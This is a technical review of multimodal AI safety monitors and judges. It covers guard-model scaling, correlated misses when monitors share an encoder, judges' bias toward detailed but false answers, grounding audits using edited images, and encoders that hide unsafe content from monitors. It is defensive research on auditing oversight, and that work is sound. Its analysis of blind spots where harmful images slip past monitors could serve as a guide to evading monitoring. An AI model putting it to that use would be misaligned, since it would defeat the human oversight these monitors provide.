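Between the 4B and 235B versions of Qwen3-VL, the score rose by less than 2 points on weapons and by 29 on UnsafeBench. A larger backbone apparently helps little with recognising a weapon, but more with deciding which of many kinds of picture count as harmful. Fine-tuning helped more than increasing model size in every row. SingGuard-4B beat the plain 235B model by 10 points on weapons with about a sixtieth of the parameters.

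These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the backbone. The 235B model is sparse and has a slightly larger encoder than the 4B model. Bai and colleagues also trained the smallest SingGuard, the 2B version, to imitate the 8B one, which raised its average score on images from 87.6 to 90.3, close to the larger model's 91.0. A developer may therefore need the larger model only during training.

Similar F1 scores can also hide a difference that matters to an operator. On the images in SingGuard-Bench, the 2B and 8B versions both scored about 81. The published precision and recall imply that the 2B version missed 8.5% of harmful images and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless ones, while the 8B version missed 3.9% and wrongly flagged 15%. (The figures for the 4B version are identical to its results on a multilingual text benchmark and do not fit the number of images, so they are probably a copying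 error.)

A larger backbone seems more useful when the policy changes. After *SafeVision*'s training, the 2B and 8B versions reached 91.8% and 92.0% on VisionHarm-T. But when Xu and colleagues introduced new categories such as gambling, the 2B version tended to keep using the categories from training, while the 8B version adapted much better.

Longer reasoning follows the same pattern. SingGuard can answer immediately, which takes 0.43 seconds, or first check the image against each rule, which takes 7.28 seconds. The slower mode raised the average from 90.6 to 91.2 on images and from 72.0% to 74.2% on tests with changed rules.

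A third mode uses the slow check only when the model is unsure. It calculates its confidence in its first answer y, which is either "safe" or "unsafe", as

confidence = p(y) / [p(safe) + p(unsafe)],

and stops there if the confidence is high enough. This works for borderline images, but it may not help with a lost detail. If the visual tokens contain no trace of the pistol, the photograph looks like an ordinary street scene, so the model may well be confident that it is safe. Even if it continued, it would reason from the same visual tokens.

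### Two monitors with one encoder

An operator might run two safety monitors so that each catches what the other misses. Suppose that each misses 10% of harmful items. If their misses are independent, both miss the same item

10% × 10% = 1%

of the time.

Now suppose that both use the same encoder, and that for 8% of harmful items the encoder loses the decisive detail, so that both monitors miss them. These items account for 8 of each monitor's 10 percentage points. If the remaining misses are independent, the share that both miss is

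s + (m − s)² / (1 − s),

where m is each monitor's miss rate and s is the share lost in the encoder. With m = 0.10 and s = 0.08, the result is 8.04%. Out of 10,000 harmful items, 804 get past both monitors instead of 100. The second monitor catches only about 20% of what the first one misses, compared with 90% if their misses are independent. Adding more monitors with the same encoder cannot bring the figure below 8%.

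The calculation assumes that neither monitor guesses correctly from context. If a frightened cashier makes the robbery evident, a monitor may flag the image without any information about the gun, so fewer items get past both monitors.

Using monitors with different encoders helps only to the extent that the encoders lose different details. If each of two encoders loses the decisive detail in 8% of harmful items, but only half of those items are the same for both, about 4.2% of harmful items get past both monitors. Some overlap is likely, because a pistol five pixels long is hard for any encoder. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* also found that a blur that did not affect one model rarely changed the answers of five others.

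The 8% is an invented figure, but shared encoders are common. GuardReasoner-VL-7B and ProGuard-7B both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so running both may add less protection than an operator would expect from their separate scores. An operator can check this by running both on the same labelled harmful items and counting how many both miss. If that number is far higher than it would be if their errors were independent, the cause could be the shared encoder, but it could also be similar training labels or policies.

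This joint count is a better basis for choosing a second monitor than accuracy alone. If the first monitor misses 10% of harmful items, a second that independently misses 15% would leave 1.5% undetected, compared with 8% for a more accurate monitor that has the same blind spots as the first.

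## Can a multimodal judge be trusted on what it sees?

Multimodal judges often prefer an answer that contradicts the image, even when the same model perceives the image correctly. Newer judges do better on most tests, but a high overall score does not mean a judge will catch a particular visual error. Developers therefore need to test each judge on the kind of detail it will check.

### How a judge's mistakes spread

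Developers use judges to filter training data, choose among several answers, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose a photograph shows a man holding a small pistol, and a model in training describes it several times. Some descriptions mention a pistol and others a phone. If the judge cannot tell which is right and the phone descriptions read better, training will make the model answer "phone" more often. Even if the model's encoder captured the pistol, training will make the backbone less likely to report it. Testing the trained model with the same judge will not reveal the problem, just as a second safety monitor with the same encoder misses much of what the first one missed.

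Choosing among answers can multiply an error. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers contain an invented detail, and that the judge always prefers those answers because they sound more specific. If the judge picks the best of eight answers, the share of picked answers with an invented detail is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%.

Judges can also make a model's answers much more accurate. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o choose among eight answers from LLaVA-OneVision-7B to questions from academic subjects, and accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

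### Is perception the main weakness?

*VL-RewardBench* contains 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about images, and the judge has to pick the better answer in each pair. Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at basic perception. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%.

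This comparison is skewed because the researchers kept a perception pair only if four small models had all misjudged it, and they did not filter the reasoning pairs this way. On randomly chosen pairs, Gemini models scored above 95%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the two strongest judges, also doesn't fit the pattern. It was right on 72.5% of the pairs about invented or misdescribed content and on 64.2% of the reasoning pairs. The benchmark shows that judges can fail at simple perception, but not that perception limits them more than reasoning does.

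Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, tested newer judges on 4,000 pairs. In three of the four tasks, the judge compares generated images, edited images, or answers that mix text and images. In the fourth, it compares two attempts to reason about a visual problem. These are some of the results in percent, where guessing gives 50%:

| Judge | Image generation | Image editing | Text with images | Reasoning | Average |
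|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.3 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 49.3 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.7 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 50.7 |

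The corresponding figure for people is over 90%, but the researchers discarded pairs on which the human annotators disagreed. For the first three tasks, they also discarded pairs on which nearly all of a group of judges agreed. Both steps widen the gap between judges and people.

More recent scores are scarce. The Wizwand leaderboard *Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.1 on image generation, barely above its predecessor. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

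A judge can disagree with people about a generated image because of taste, so the reasoning task is more informative about perception. In that task, one attempt is correct and the other has a wrong answer or seriously flawed reasoning. Judges strongly favoured attempts that included sketches or other images. GPT-5 chose the correct attempt 88.2% of the time when only that attempt contained images, but 38.9% of the time when only the incorrect one did. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy differed by 17.9 points between the two cases.

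Safety questions may be even harder for judges. The best judges scored 72% on the original *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which found the most room for improvement in safety and reasoning.

### A preference for the fuller answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' accuracy with and without the image. Across six judges and two benchmarks, adding the image raised accuracy by at most 4 points. On one benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o scored 65.5% without the images and 66.5% with them.

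This does not prove that judges ignore images. In 68% of the pairs on that benchmark, the answer people preferred was also the more informative one, meaning it gave more explanation, facts or context. A judge can get most of those pairs right from the text alone.

The other 32% are more revealing. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of those where they preferred the less informative one. Zou and colleagues call this 59-point difference *informativeness bias*. Length explains only part of it, since GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points when both answers were about equally long.

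In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One said that the image does not show the name, and the other gave a name and claimed it was written on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although when the researchers asked the same model directly, it correctly answered that the name was not visible.

Some pairs in the 32% contain no such error. People may have preferred the shorter answer in those pairs because it was clearer, so 26.3% is not exactly the rate at which GPT-4o catches false details.

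The researchers' remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image and merge them into one reference text, then compare the original answers with that text. It raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 75.8%. Where people preferred the less informative answer, it raised accuracy to 45.3%, a large gain but still below the 50% that guessing would give. In a test with another judge, BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison.

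### Correct perception, wrong verdict

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge fails to act on something it can perceive. They changed only a visual detail in correct answers, such as a colour or a number, and kept the reasoning the same. They counted an error when the judge did not score the false version below the correct one.

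The researchers also asked each judge directly about the image. If it got this question wrong too, they counted the error as misperception. If it answered correctly, they counted the error as a failure to act on its own perception. The table gives each as a share of all comparisons:

| Judge | Misperceived | Perceived, not acted on | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
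| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after the new training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

In more than half of the errors in each row, the judge had answered the direct question correctly, so it probably had the visual information but did not use it in its verdict. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, however. A direct question also tells the judge what to look for, whereas a judge reading a long answer has to work out which claim needs checking.

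In the new training, Park and colleagues had the judge rank three answers: a correct one, one with a visual error, and one with errors in both perception and reasoning. The right order earned a reward of 1, the reverse order earned 0, and the orders in between earned ⅓ or ⅔. After training on about 3,000 such sets, the judge's failures to act on what it perceived fell by almost half, while its misperceptions fell by less than a third. The training may have mainly taught the judge to use what it already perceived.

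The test errors were of the same kind as those in training, so the improvement may be smaller for errors that models make on their own. The visual errors also contributed little to the improvement in general judging. In a separate comparison, training on ordinary preference data raised Flex-Judge's correlation with human scores from 0.404 to 0.454, while training on the data with visual errors and the same type of reward raised it to 0.458. Rewarding the order of all three answers raised it further, to 0.476.

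### Editing the image to test the judge

Another way to test whether a judge uses the image is to keep the text fixed and edit the image. Suppose a chart shows a bar at 60, and an answer claims the value is 40. The judge should reject the answer. If an auditor then redraws the bar at 40, the answer becomes true, and the judge should accept it.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, turn this into a *Verdict Grounding Score*:

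G = F − N

F is the share of cases where the verdict changes after an edit that makes the false answer true. N, the instability, is the share where it changes after a harmless re-encoding of the image. Subtracting N from F corrects for changes unrelated to the content.

G is 0 for a judge that ignores the image and 1 for one that always follows it correctly. A judge that reads every image correctly but always gives the opposite verdict would also score 1, so G measures use of the image rather than accuracy.

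The *detection rate*, D, is the share of cases in which the judge scores the true version of an answer higher than the false one. Both versions are about the original chart, one claiming 60 and the other 40, so measuring D requires no edited image.

A low G may mean that the judge ignores the image, that it uses the image but doesn't detect the edit, or that it detects the edit but its language prior overrides the visual evidence. If an auditor replaces a distant pistol with a phone, for example, resizing may leave the visual tokens almost unchanged, so the verdict would stay the same however well the judge used them. Khanbayov and Kurban call this ambiguity the *perceptibility confound*.

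### Calculating the missed edits

The detection rate helps to separate the two explanations. In the chart example:

1. On the original chart, the judge scores the true answer higher if it reads the bar as 60. D is therefore the share of original images that it reads correctly.
2. The judge rejects the answer "40" on the original chart. It accepts the same answer on the edited chart if it now reads the bar as 40. F is therefore the share of edited images that it reads correctly.
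3. The difference, D − F, is the *missed-edit rate*. Since F = G + N,

missed-edit rate = (D − G) − N.

With a detection rate of 0.80, a grounding score of 0.50 and an instability of 0.05, the missed-edit rate is

(0.80 − 0.50) − 0.05 = 0.25.

The judge reads 80 of 100 original images correctly but only 55 of the edited ones. An auditor who saw only the score of 0.50 might conclude that the judge ignores half the images.

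The 25 is a net figure. For example, the judge may have missed 30 edits to images it had read correctly, but read 5 edited images correctly whose originals it had misread.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading matches the claim in the text.
- Without the image, the true and false answers are equally plausible, and the judge scores both on the same scale.
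- The judge never misreads the original as exactly the false value. This fails when there are only two possible values. A judge that can only choose between "phone" and "pistol" and misreads the pistol must read it as a phone. An auditor could allow more possibilities, such as a wallet or a torch.
- Any randomness in the judge is the same for the original and edited images.

If the two answers are equally plausible, a judge that cannot see the image could not beat 50% at detection. A detection rate reliably above 50% is therefore evidence that the judge uses the image, even if its grounding score is close to zero.

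### An audit of nine judges

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on 100 questions about charts (ChartQA), 104 from HallusionBench, 16 about comparing bars (from MathVista) and 22 about state capitals on a map (from ScienceQA). These are the averages over the four sets:

| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate | Missed-edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
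| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The averages give the 16 MathVista questions as much weight as the 104 from HallusionBench. On the two larger sets alone, Gemini-3.5-Flash averages 0.58 for grounding and 0.83 for detection.

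On both larger sets, every judge's grounding score was lower than its detection rate, and the typical judge acted on only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. HallusionBench has only two possible answers, though, so the formula does not strictly apply there.

The researchers then looked for false alarms, cases where an auditor would wrongly conclude that a judge ignores the image. In 6 of the 36 combinations of judge and question set, the grounding score was below 0.20 and the detection rate was above 50%. They call all six "certified false alarms", but in three of them the detection rate was only 51% to 58% on about 100 questions, and in a fourth it was 56% on 16 questions. These four results could easily be chance if a judge without the image would score 50%.

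The other two cases are convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 71% of the errors on HallusionBench and had a grounding score of 0.19. Llama-3.2-Vision detected all 22 errors on the map questions and had a grounding score of 0.

That last case also shows a problem with the formula. Llama's scores did change after the edits, but they rarely crossed the threshold for a different verdict. Suppose a judge passes any answer that scores above 5 out of 10, and an edit that makes a false answer true raises its score from 6 to 9. The verdict is "pass" both times, so the formula counts the edit as missed, even though the judge's score reflected it. The missed-edit rate is therefore better understood as the share of edits that did not change the verdict, whatever the reason.

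Another experiment varied how far a bar's value was changed. For three of four judges, larger edits did not change the verdict more often than smaller ones, and for the fourth the increase was tiny. This casts doubt on the idea that the edits were simply too small to notice.

Neither measure reliably predicted which judge would choose well among several answers. On a set of chart answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong one 11% of the time, the best result of eight judges, although its detection rate on charts was 21%. Llama-3.2-Vision picked a wrong one 71% of the time. A judge may rank the true answer first without separating it clearly from each false one, so a detection test cannot replace a test of choosing among answers.

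### Do newer or larger judges do better?

Newer judges usually do better. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored well above Gemini-2.5-Flash on grounding and detection. The two models had the same missed-edit rate, so the newer model's accuracy improved about equally on original and edited images.

But a newer model can improve on one measure and do worse on another. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 8 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on average in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. When Khanbayov and Kurban tested Qwen3-VL-8B separately from the nine judges, it averaged only 0.18 for grounding and 0.44 for detection, well below the older Qwen model. They had predicted in writing before the test that its grounding score would not exceed its detection rate, and this held on all four question sets.

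Larger judges also tend to agree with people more often. Gemma 3 is the cleanest comparison because all its sizes use the same frozen encoder. Its average in the tests by Hu and colleagues rose from 50.7% at 4 billion parameters to 57.3% at 27 billion. All the gain came from the three tasks about generated content, and every size stayed at chance on reasoning.

The larger Gemma models were also more biased toward answers with images. When the correct answer had only text and the incorrect one included images, the 4B model chose correctly 36.0% of the time and the 27B model 10.5%.

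Larger models do not always score higher, even within a model family. Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 62.9% and the 32B version averaged 64.6%, though the 235B model is sparse.

Training a model to judge can improve its accuracy more than making it larger. In the tests by Li and colleagues, such training raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B by 14.7 points, while the 90B version of Llama 3.2 scored 11 points higher than the 11B version. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score answers, reached 70.0% on the same benchmark, where GPT-4o had scored 62.4%. VisualPRM-8B came second in the nine-judge audit, where it was the only specially trained judge.

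Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over nine judgments and measured gains of about 1 point for GPT and Gemini models and none for Qwen3-VL. Repetition can average out random variation, but it cannot restore a detail that the encoder lost.

### What to measure before relying on a judge

An auditor should start with the images and errors that the judge will face in use. To test a judge for weapon descriptions, for example, the auditor could write pairs of answers that differ only in whether a man is holding a pistol, a phone or a wallet, with the object at several sizes. The useful measurements are:

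- **Detection on the original images.** This is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the true answer higher.
- **Detection without the images.** If it is well above 50%, the wording gives the answer away and the pairs need rewriting.
- **The answer to a direct question about the object.** If the judge identifies the pistol but still prefers the answer "phone", training it to use its perception may help. If it cannot identify the pistol, a sharper image or a better encoder may be necessary.
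- **Pairs in which the false answer is more detailed.** Without them, a judge that simply prefers detail can score well.
- **Choices among realistic answers.** If developers will use the judge to pick the best of eight, the auditor should count how often it picks a visually false one.

An auditor can supplement these measurements with a grounding score from edited images, but should report that score with the detection rate and the instability. Comparing numerical scores as well as verdicts also helps, because an edit can change the judge's score without pushing it across the threshold for a different verdict.

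The samples need to be larger than those in the nine-judge audit. With 22 pairs, a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With about 250 pairs, the margin is about 5 points. The auditor needs that many pairs for each type and size of object that matters, because good results on large pistols may hide failures on small ones.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns still images. *Omni-Reward* notes that most models for scoring answers offer little support for video or audio, but auditors can build similar tests for both. They could record the same sentence as a joke and as a threat, or film two people hitting each other, varying who strikes first, and check whether the judge prefers the description that matches each recording.

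## What brings lost information back?

Absent information can only return if the encoder gets a new view of the original input, such as an enlarged crop. Inaccessible and unused information is already inside the model, so training or a different way of asking may recover it without extra pixels. Most of the measured gains come from tests of general perception rather than safety.

### Enlarging part of the image

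In the first example, Gemma 4 shrank a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels until the knife in it measured about 27 by 5 pixels. If a system also cuts out a region of 1,000 by 750 pixels around the knife and encodes it separately, the knife measures about 109 by 18 pixels in that crop, which uses another 266 visual tokens.

The system has to choose the right region, though. If the small version of the photograph contains no trace of the knife, nothing in it leads the model to zoom in there. A monitor can check every region instead, which takes 16 crops and 4,256 tokens, or more if the crops overlap so that no border cuts the knife in two. Checking every region also multiplies false alarms, as checking a video frame by frame does.

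Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *ZoomGain*, used crops to find details that models overlook:

1. A model describes the same region twice, once inside a red box in the full image and once as an enlarged crop.
2. A language model picks a detail that only the second description makes clear, such as the colour of a runner's shoes, and writes a question about it.
3. Several models have to answer the question reliably from the crop. The researchers discard questions that models can answer without the image.
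4. For multiple-choice questions, the wrong options include mistakes that models made when they received the full image.

The best of 28 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 61.08 on the resulting 1,000 questions, and only five models scored above 50. Qwen3-VL-8B got 15.89% of the English multiple-choice questions right, less than the 21.5% expected from guessing. Its score is a poor measure of how well it perceives ordinary photographs, because the questions cover details that a strong model had failed to describe.

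Shen and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on 9,000 such questions, using only the full images. The 9B model gained 11 points on O3-Bench, which tests perception and multi-step reasoning. Both models also became better at recognising, from the full image, details that had previously required zooming.

Any detail a model learned to read this way must have survived in the pixels the encoder received. A successful crop therefore does not prove that the information was absent from the full image. A developer whose monitor succeeds only on crops could try this kind of training first, since it adds no computation when the monitor runs.

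Another trained model, ZwZ-8B, scored 47.85, which is 18 points above the Qwen3-VL-8B model it started from and slightly above Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters (45.16). The comparison with Qwen3.5 somewhat favours ZwZ-8B because the benchmark's images come from the collection used to build ZwZ-8B's training data, and some of the wrong options are mistakes the 397B model made.

### Adding an encoder, or training it with the rest

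A second encoder helps if it keeps details that the first one drops, but adding one usually requires training. *Enhancing Perception Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs with Training-Free Fusion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that connecting ten encoders to a 7-billion-parameter language model takes 3,840 GPU hours and costs about $20,000. Those ten encoders can be combined in 1,023 ways.

Their own method, VisionFuse, needs no training. It takes two finished multimodal models that started from the same language model and places the visual tokens from both encoders one after the other. It then merges the two backbones:

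Θ_merged = Θ_pre + λ Σ_i (Θ_i − Θ_pre)

Θ_pre is the weights of the original language model, and Θ_i is the weights of backbone i after multimodal training. The formula adds up the changes that training made to each backbone, scaled by λ.

Merging MiniGemini-8B and SLIME-8B raised the average score by more than 4%. One question was about a word on a coin. SLIME missed the final "y", while MiniGemini read the "y" but got earlier letters wrong. The merged model read the word correctly. It also receives more visual tokens, prepared in two different ways, so part of the gain may come from extra detail rather than differences between the encoders.

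The encoder can also be trained together with the backbone, but this did no better than separate pretraining in the comparison by Brown and colleagues. For video, sampling frames more densely and using a projector that keeps the time steps play a similar role to higher resolution.

### Learning from specialist encoders

Specialist encoders can also help during training without becoming part of the finished model. In *Elevating Visual Perception in Multimodal LLMs with Visual Embedding Distillation* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the specialists were encoders for depth, for object outlines and for image generation. The method, VisPer-LM, works like this:

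1. The model processes an image through its usual encoder, projector and backbone.
2. Small extra networks read certain backbone layers and try to predict the features that each specialist computes for the same image.
3. Training reduces the error of these predictions along with the usual error in predicting text.
4. After this stage, the developers remove the extra networks and the specialists.

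The first stage of training changes the projector but not the encoder or the backbone, so it makes information in the encoder's features easier to use but cannot add information that the encoder has dropped. Jain and colleagues report average gains of up to 2.5%, with gains of 8.7% on questions about depth and 5.6% on those about distance.

They also built a model that received the features of all four encoders directly. Probes could predict the specialists' features more accurately from that model's backbone than from VisPer-LM's, yet VisPer-LM scored higher on the benchmarks. A model evidently doesn't always answer better when probes can recover more information from its backbone, even though probe scores for depth had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on a visual benchmark.

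The specialist model has to suit the harm it is meant to prevent. Learning from a depth encoder might help a driving system judge how far away a pedestrian is, but it would probably do little to help a monitor tell a phone from a pistol.

### Writing down the details first

Models in *DISSECT* often answered better from their own descriptions than directly from the image, so making a model write down what it perceives can recover some unused information. Endo and Yeung-Levy built their Extract+Think method for small models around this idea. As in their downscaling experiment, one model writes notes on the image and a second, text-only model answers from them. Extract+Think also trains the first model to write down the visual details relevant to each question (*visual extraction tuning*) and has the second model reason step by step over the notes before it answers.

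The smaller version of Extract+Think outperformed PrismCaptioner, an earlier two-stage system, on a wide range of tasks, even though its first-stage model was about 12 times smaller and its second-stage model about 41 times smaller. A version trained from scratch outperformed LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B while using 95% fewer visual training examples.

A comparison between a single model and a system that splits the work between two models may not be fair. When Endo and Yeung-Levy trained the first model only to describe images, their two-stage system beat single models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. But its second model had 8 billion parameters, so stronger reasoning may explain part of the gain.

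The notes are useful for safety monitoring because an operator can check whether they mention the weapon. But writing them can also lose information. A model told only to describe the scene may leave out a small object that it would mention if told to "list what each person is holding." Some details, such as a slight tremor in a voice, are also hard to put into words.

Training can target unused information directly instead, as it did for the judge that learned to rank visually false answers below correct ones.

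### Does native pretraining remove the encoder's limit?

The clearest test of native pretraining is a model that has no pretrained encoder at all.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained such models in six sizes, which use between 71 million and 3 billion parameters per token. They trained each size twice on the same text in the same order. One version received the images, and the other received blank filler of the same length in their place. The researchers then compared how well the two predicted the text that accompanied the images:

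gap = (L_blank − L_image) / L_image,

where L is the prediction error. As the compute spent on multimodal data grew about 24-fold, the gap rose from 3.35% to 8.09%. Each doubling of compute increased it by roughly a fifth. Error on text without images hardly changed, so learning from images did not come at the expense of language.

This is good evidence that native models extract more information from images as they scale. It does not show that they keep small details, because recognising the general scene can be enough to make a model much better at predicting the text around a photograph. The study also does not compare native models with models that use a pretrained encoder.

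Brown and colleagues did make that comparison, and the models without an encoder did worse on visual questions. Harwath and colleagues found that the early layers of such a model can do the encoder's work, so native pretraining seems to move the encoder's limit into the backbone rather than remove it. Native pretraining does let developers enlarge the encoder along with the backbone, which the results in *NaViL* support.

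### Reading the features with a small classifier

If a probe can detect a harm from the model's internal features, an operator can use the probe as the alarm without relying on the language backbone's answer. The probe adds very little computation, and its alarm stands even if the language prior leads the model to a different answer.

In *HoliSafe*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a classifier of this kind, the *Visual Guard Module*, into LLaVA, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL models, and called the results SafeLLaVA, SafeGem and SafeQwen. The module averages the visual tokens into one vector, and a two-layer network classifies that vector as "safe" or as a type of harm, such as property crime.

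The module takes the visual tokens from the last layer of the backbone rather than directly from the encoder, so it bypasses the written answer but still depends on the backbone's processing. If a type of weapon became unreadable in the backbone, as dog breeds did in the LLaVA models that Chandhok and colleagues probed, the module would miss it. Averaging also dilutes small details, as it does in a probe.

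The table shows the module's accuracy on HoliSafe's test images. The other columns show how often the whole model complied with a harmless-looking request about an unsafe image, when it should have refused. All values are percentages:

| Model | Module's accuracy | Original model complied | Retrained model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLLaVA-7B | 89.0 | 70.9 | 22.3 |
| SafeLLaVA-13B | 90.4 | 71.8 | 3.5 |
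| SafeGem-12B | 89.3 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| SafeGem-27B | 89.6 | 57.4 | 4.6 |
| SafeQwen-7B | 90.0 | 75.0 | 13.0 |
| SafeQwen-32B | 89.1 | 75.4 | 2.5 |

The module's accuracy hardly depends on the size of the backbone, but the larger models complied much less often. This suggests that a larger backbone mainly helps the model act on a harm it can already recognise. (The larger SafeLLaVA and SafeQwen models also trained for longer than the smaller ones, but the two SafeGem models did not differ in this way.)

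The table does not show whether the module recognises harm better than the full model does, because refusing a request is a different task from labelling an image. A fairer test would be to have the same model name the type of harm in words. Lee and colleagues also retrained the encoder, projector and backbone along with the module, and their ablations vary the module's size but never remove it. The fall in compliance may therefore come mostly from the training data. General ability changed little, with average scores on four benchmarks changing by between −1.2 and +0.3 points.

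Lee and colleagues report that their models also outperform dedicated safety classifiers. Their table contains an error, since it gives SafeLLaVA-7B an F1 score below both its precision and its recall, which is impossible. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the two models that they included did much worse on images than GuardReasoner-VL-7B:

| Classifier | Images, average F1 | Surveillance video (UCF-Crime) | Video with text (VA-SafetyBench) |
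|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQwen-7B | 56.8 | 85.0 | 36.9 |
| SafeLLaVA-13B | 50.1 | 78.5 | 37.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 76.1 | 76.1 | 79.5 |

SafeQwen and SafeLLaVA did well on surveillance footage, where the harm is visible, but badly on VA-SafetyBench, where the harm can depend on the text. One would expect this from a classifier that reads only visual tokens.

### What a small classifier cannot do

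The hardest limit to fix is that an image's safety can depend on the text that accompanies it. A photograph of a kitchen knife is harmless with a question about sharpening it and alarming with a threat. HoliSafe has 573 pairs of cases that share an image, where one request is safe and the other is not. A classifier that reads only the image gives both cases in a pair the same score. A module that reads the visual tokens does the same if the image comes before the request, because those tokens cannot include information from later text.

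These cases are not a good test of perception either. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) found that models could tell the safe requests in the pairs from the unsafe ones without the image, with an AUROC of up to 0.926. (AUROC is the chance that a random unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A model that refuses the right requests on HoliSafe may therefore have learned to recognise suspicious wording.

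The small classifier also needs labelled examples of every harm, so adding a new one takes new images and more training, whereas an operator can add it to a written policy in a sentence. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) tested several image classifiers on 1,000 nude images. One that uses CLIP's features detected 97.3% of them, while Q16, which targets a wider range of harms, detected 28.5%. The set contained no harmless images, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

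Finally, a classifier on the encoder's output could detect a pistol that the backbone later fails to register, but not one that resizing had made unrecognizable. Such a classifier makes sense as an extra check for visible harms that operators know in advance, alongside a model that processes the request and the image together.

### When a safer encoder makes a worse monitor

Some developers retrain encoders to hide unsafe content from the models that use them. This could remove the information a monitor on the same encoder needs to detect that content.

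*ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) does this to CLIP. Its training data pair ordinary photographs with generated versions of the same scene, many of them unsafe. For an unsafe image v̄ with a safe counterpart v, part of the training loss is

L = −cos(V(v̄), V₀(v)),

where V is the encoder in training and V₀ is the original CLIP. The loss is lowest when the unsafe image gets the features that CLIP gives to the safe one. If training achieved this perfectly for every pair, no classifier could tell the two images apart from those features.

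The researchers put the ShieldCLIP encoder into a LLaVA model and asked for descriptions of 1,000 sexual images. The share of harmful descriptions fell from 58.6% to 12.5%. In another example, the original model described a sink full of red liquid that "appears to be blood" and suggested that someone had been injured. With ShieldCLIP, the model described a sink filled with water and a black spoon. A company may want this from a chatbot, but a monitor that relied on the second description would miss a possible injury.

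Despite the description, ShieldCLIP's features may still encode the blood, but in a changed form that LLaVA's backbone cannot use. If so, a new probe could still detect it.

There appears to be no published test of how well a trained probe detects unsafe content from ShieldCLIP's features. The closest evidence concerns Safe-CLIP, an earlier encoder with the same purpose. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues gave each encoder an unsafe image and measured how often it ranked the right caption first:

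| Encoder | Unsafe captions only | Safe and unsafe captions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.8% | 67.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 56.0% | 32.1% |
| HySAC | 82.2% | 80.5% |

Adding safe captions to the choices lowered CLIP's score by about 6 percentage points and Safe-CLIP's by 24, so Safe-CLIP matched unsafe images to safe descriptions much more often. This supports the worry about monitors, but only indirectly, because the test compares image features with caption features and Safe-CLIP's training changed both. A classifier trained on the image features alone might do better.

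Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues' encoder, HySAC, avoids much of the conflict by separating unsafe content from safe content instead of merging them. A search system can still redirect an unsafe query towards safe results. A simple threshold on HySAC's features detected 99.5% of the 1,000 nude images.

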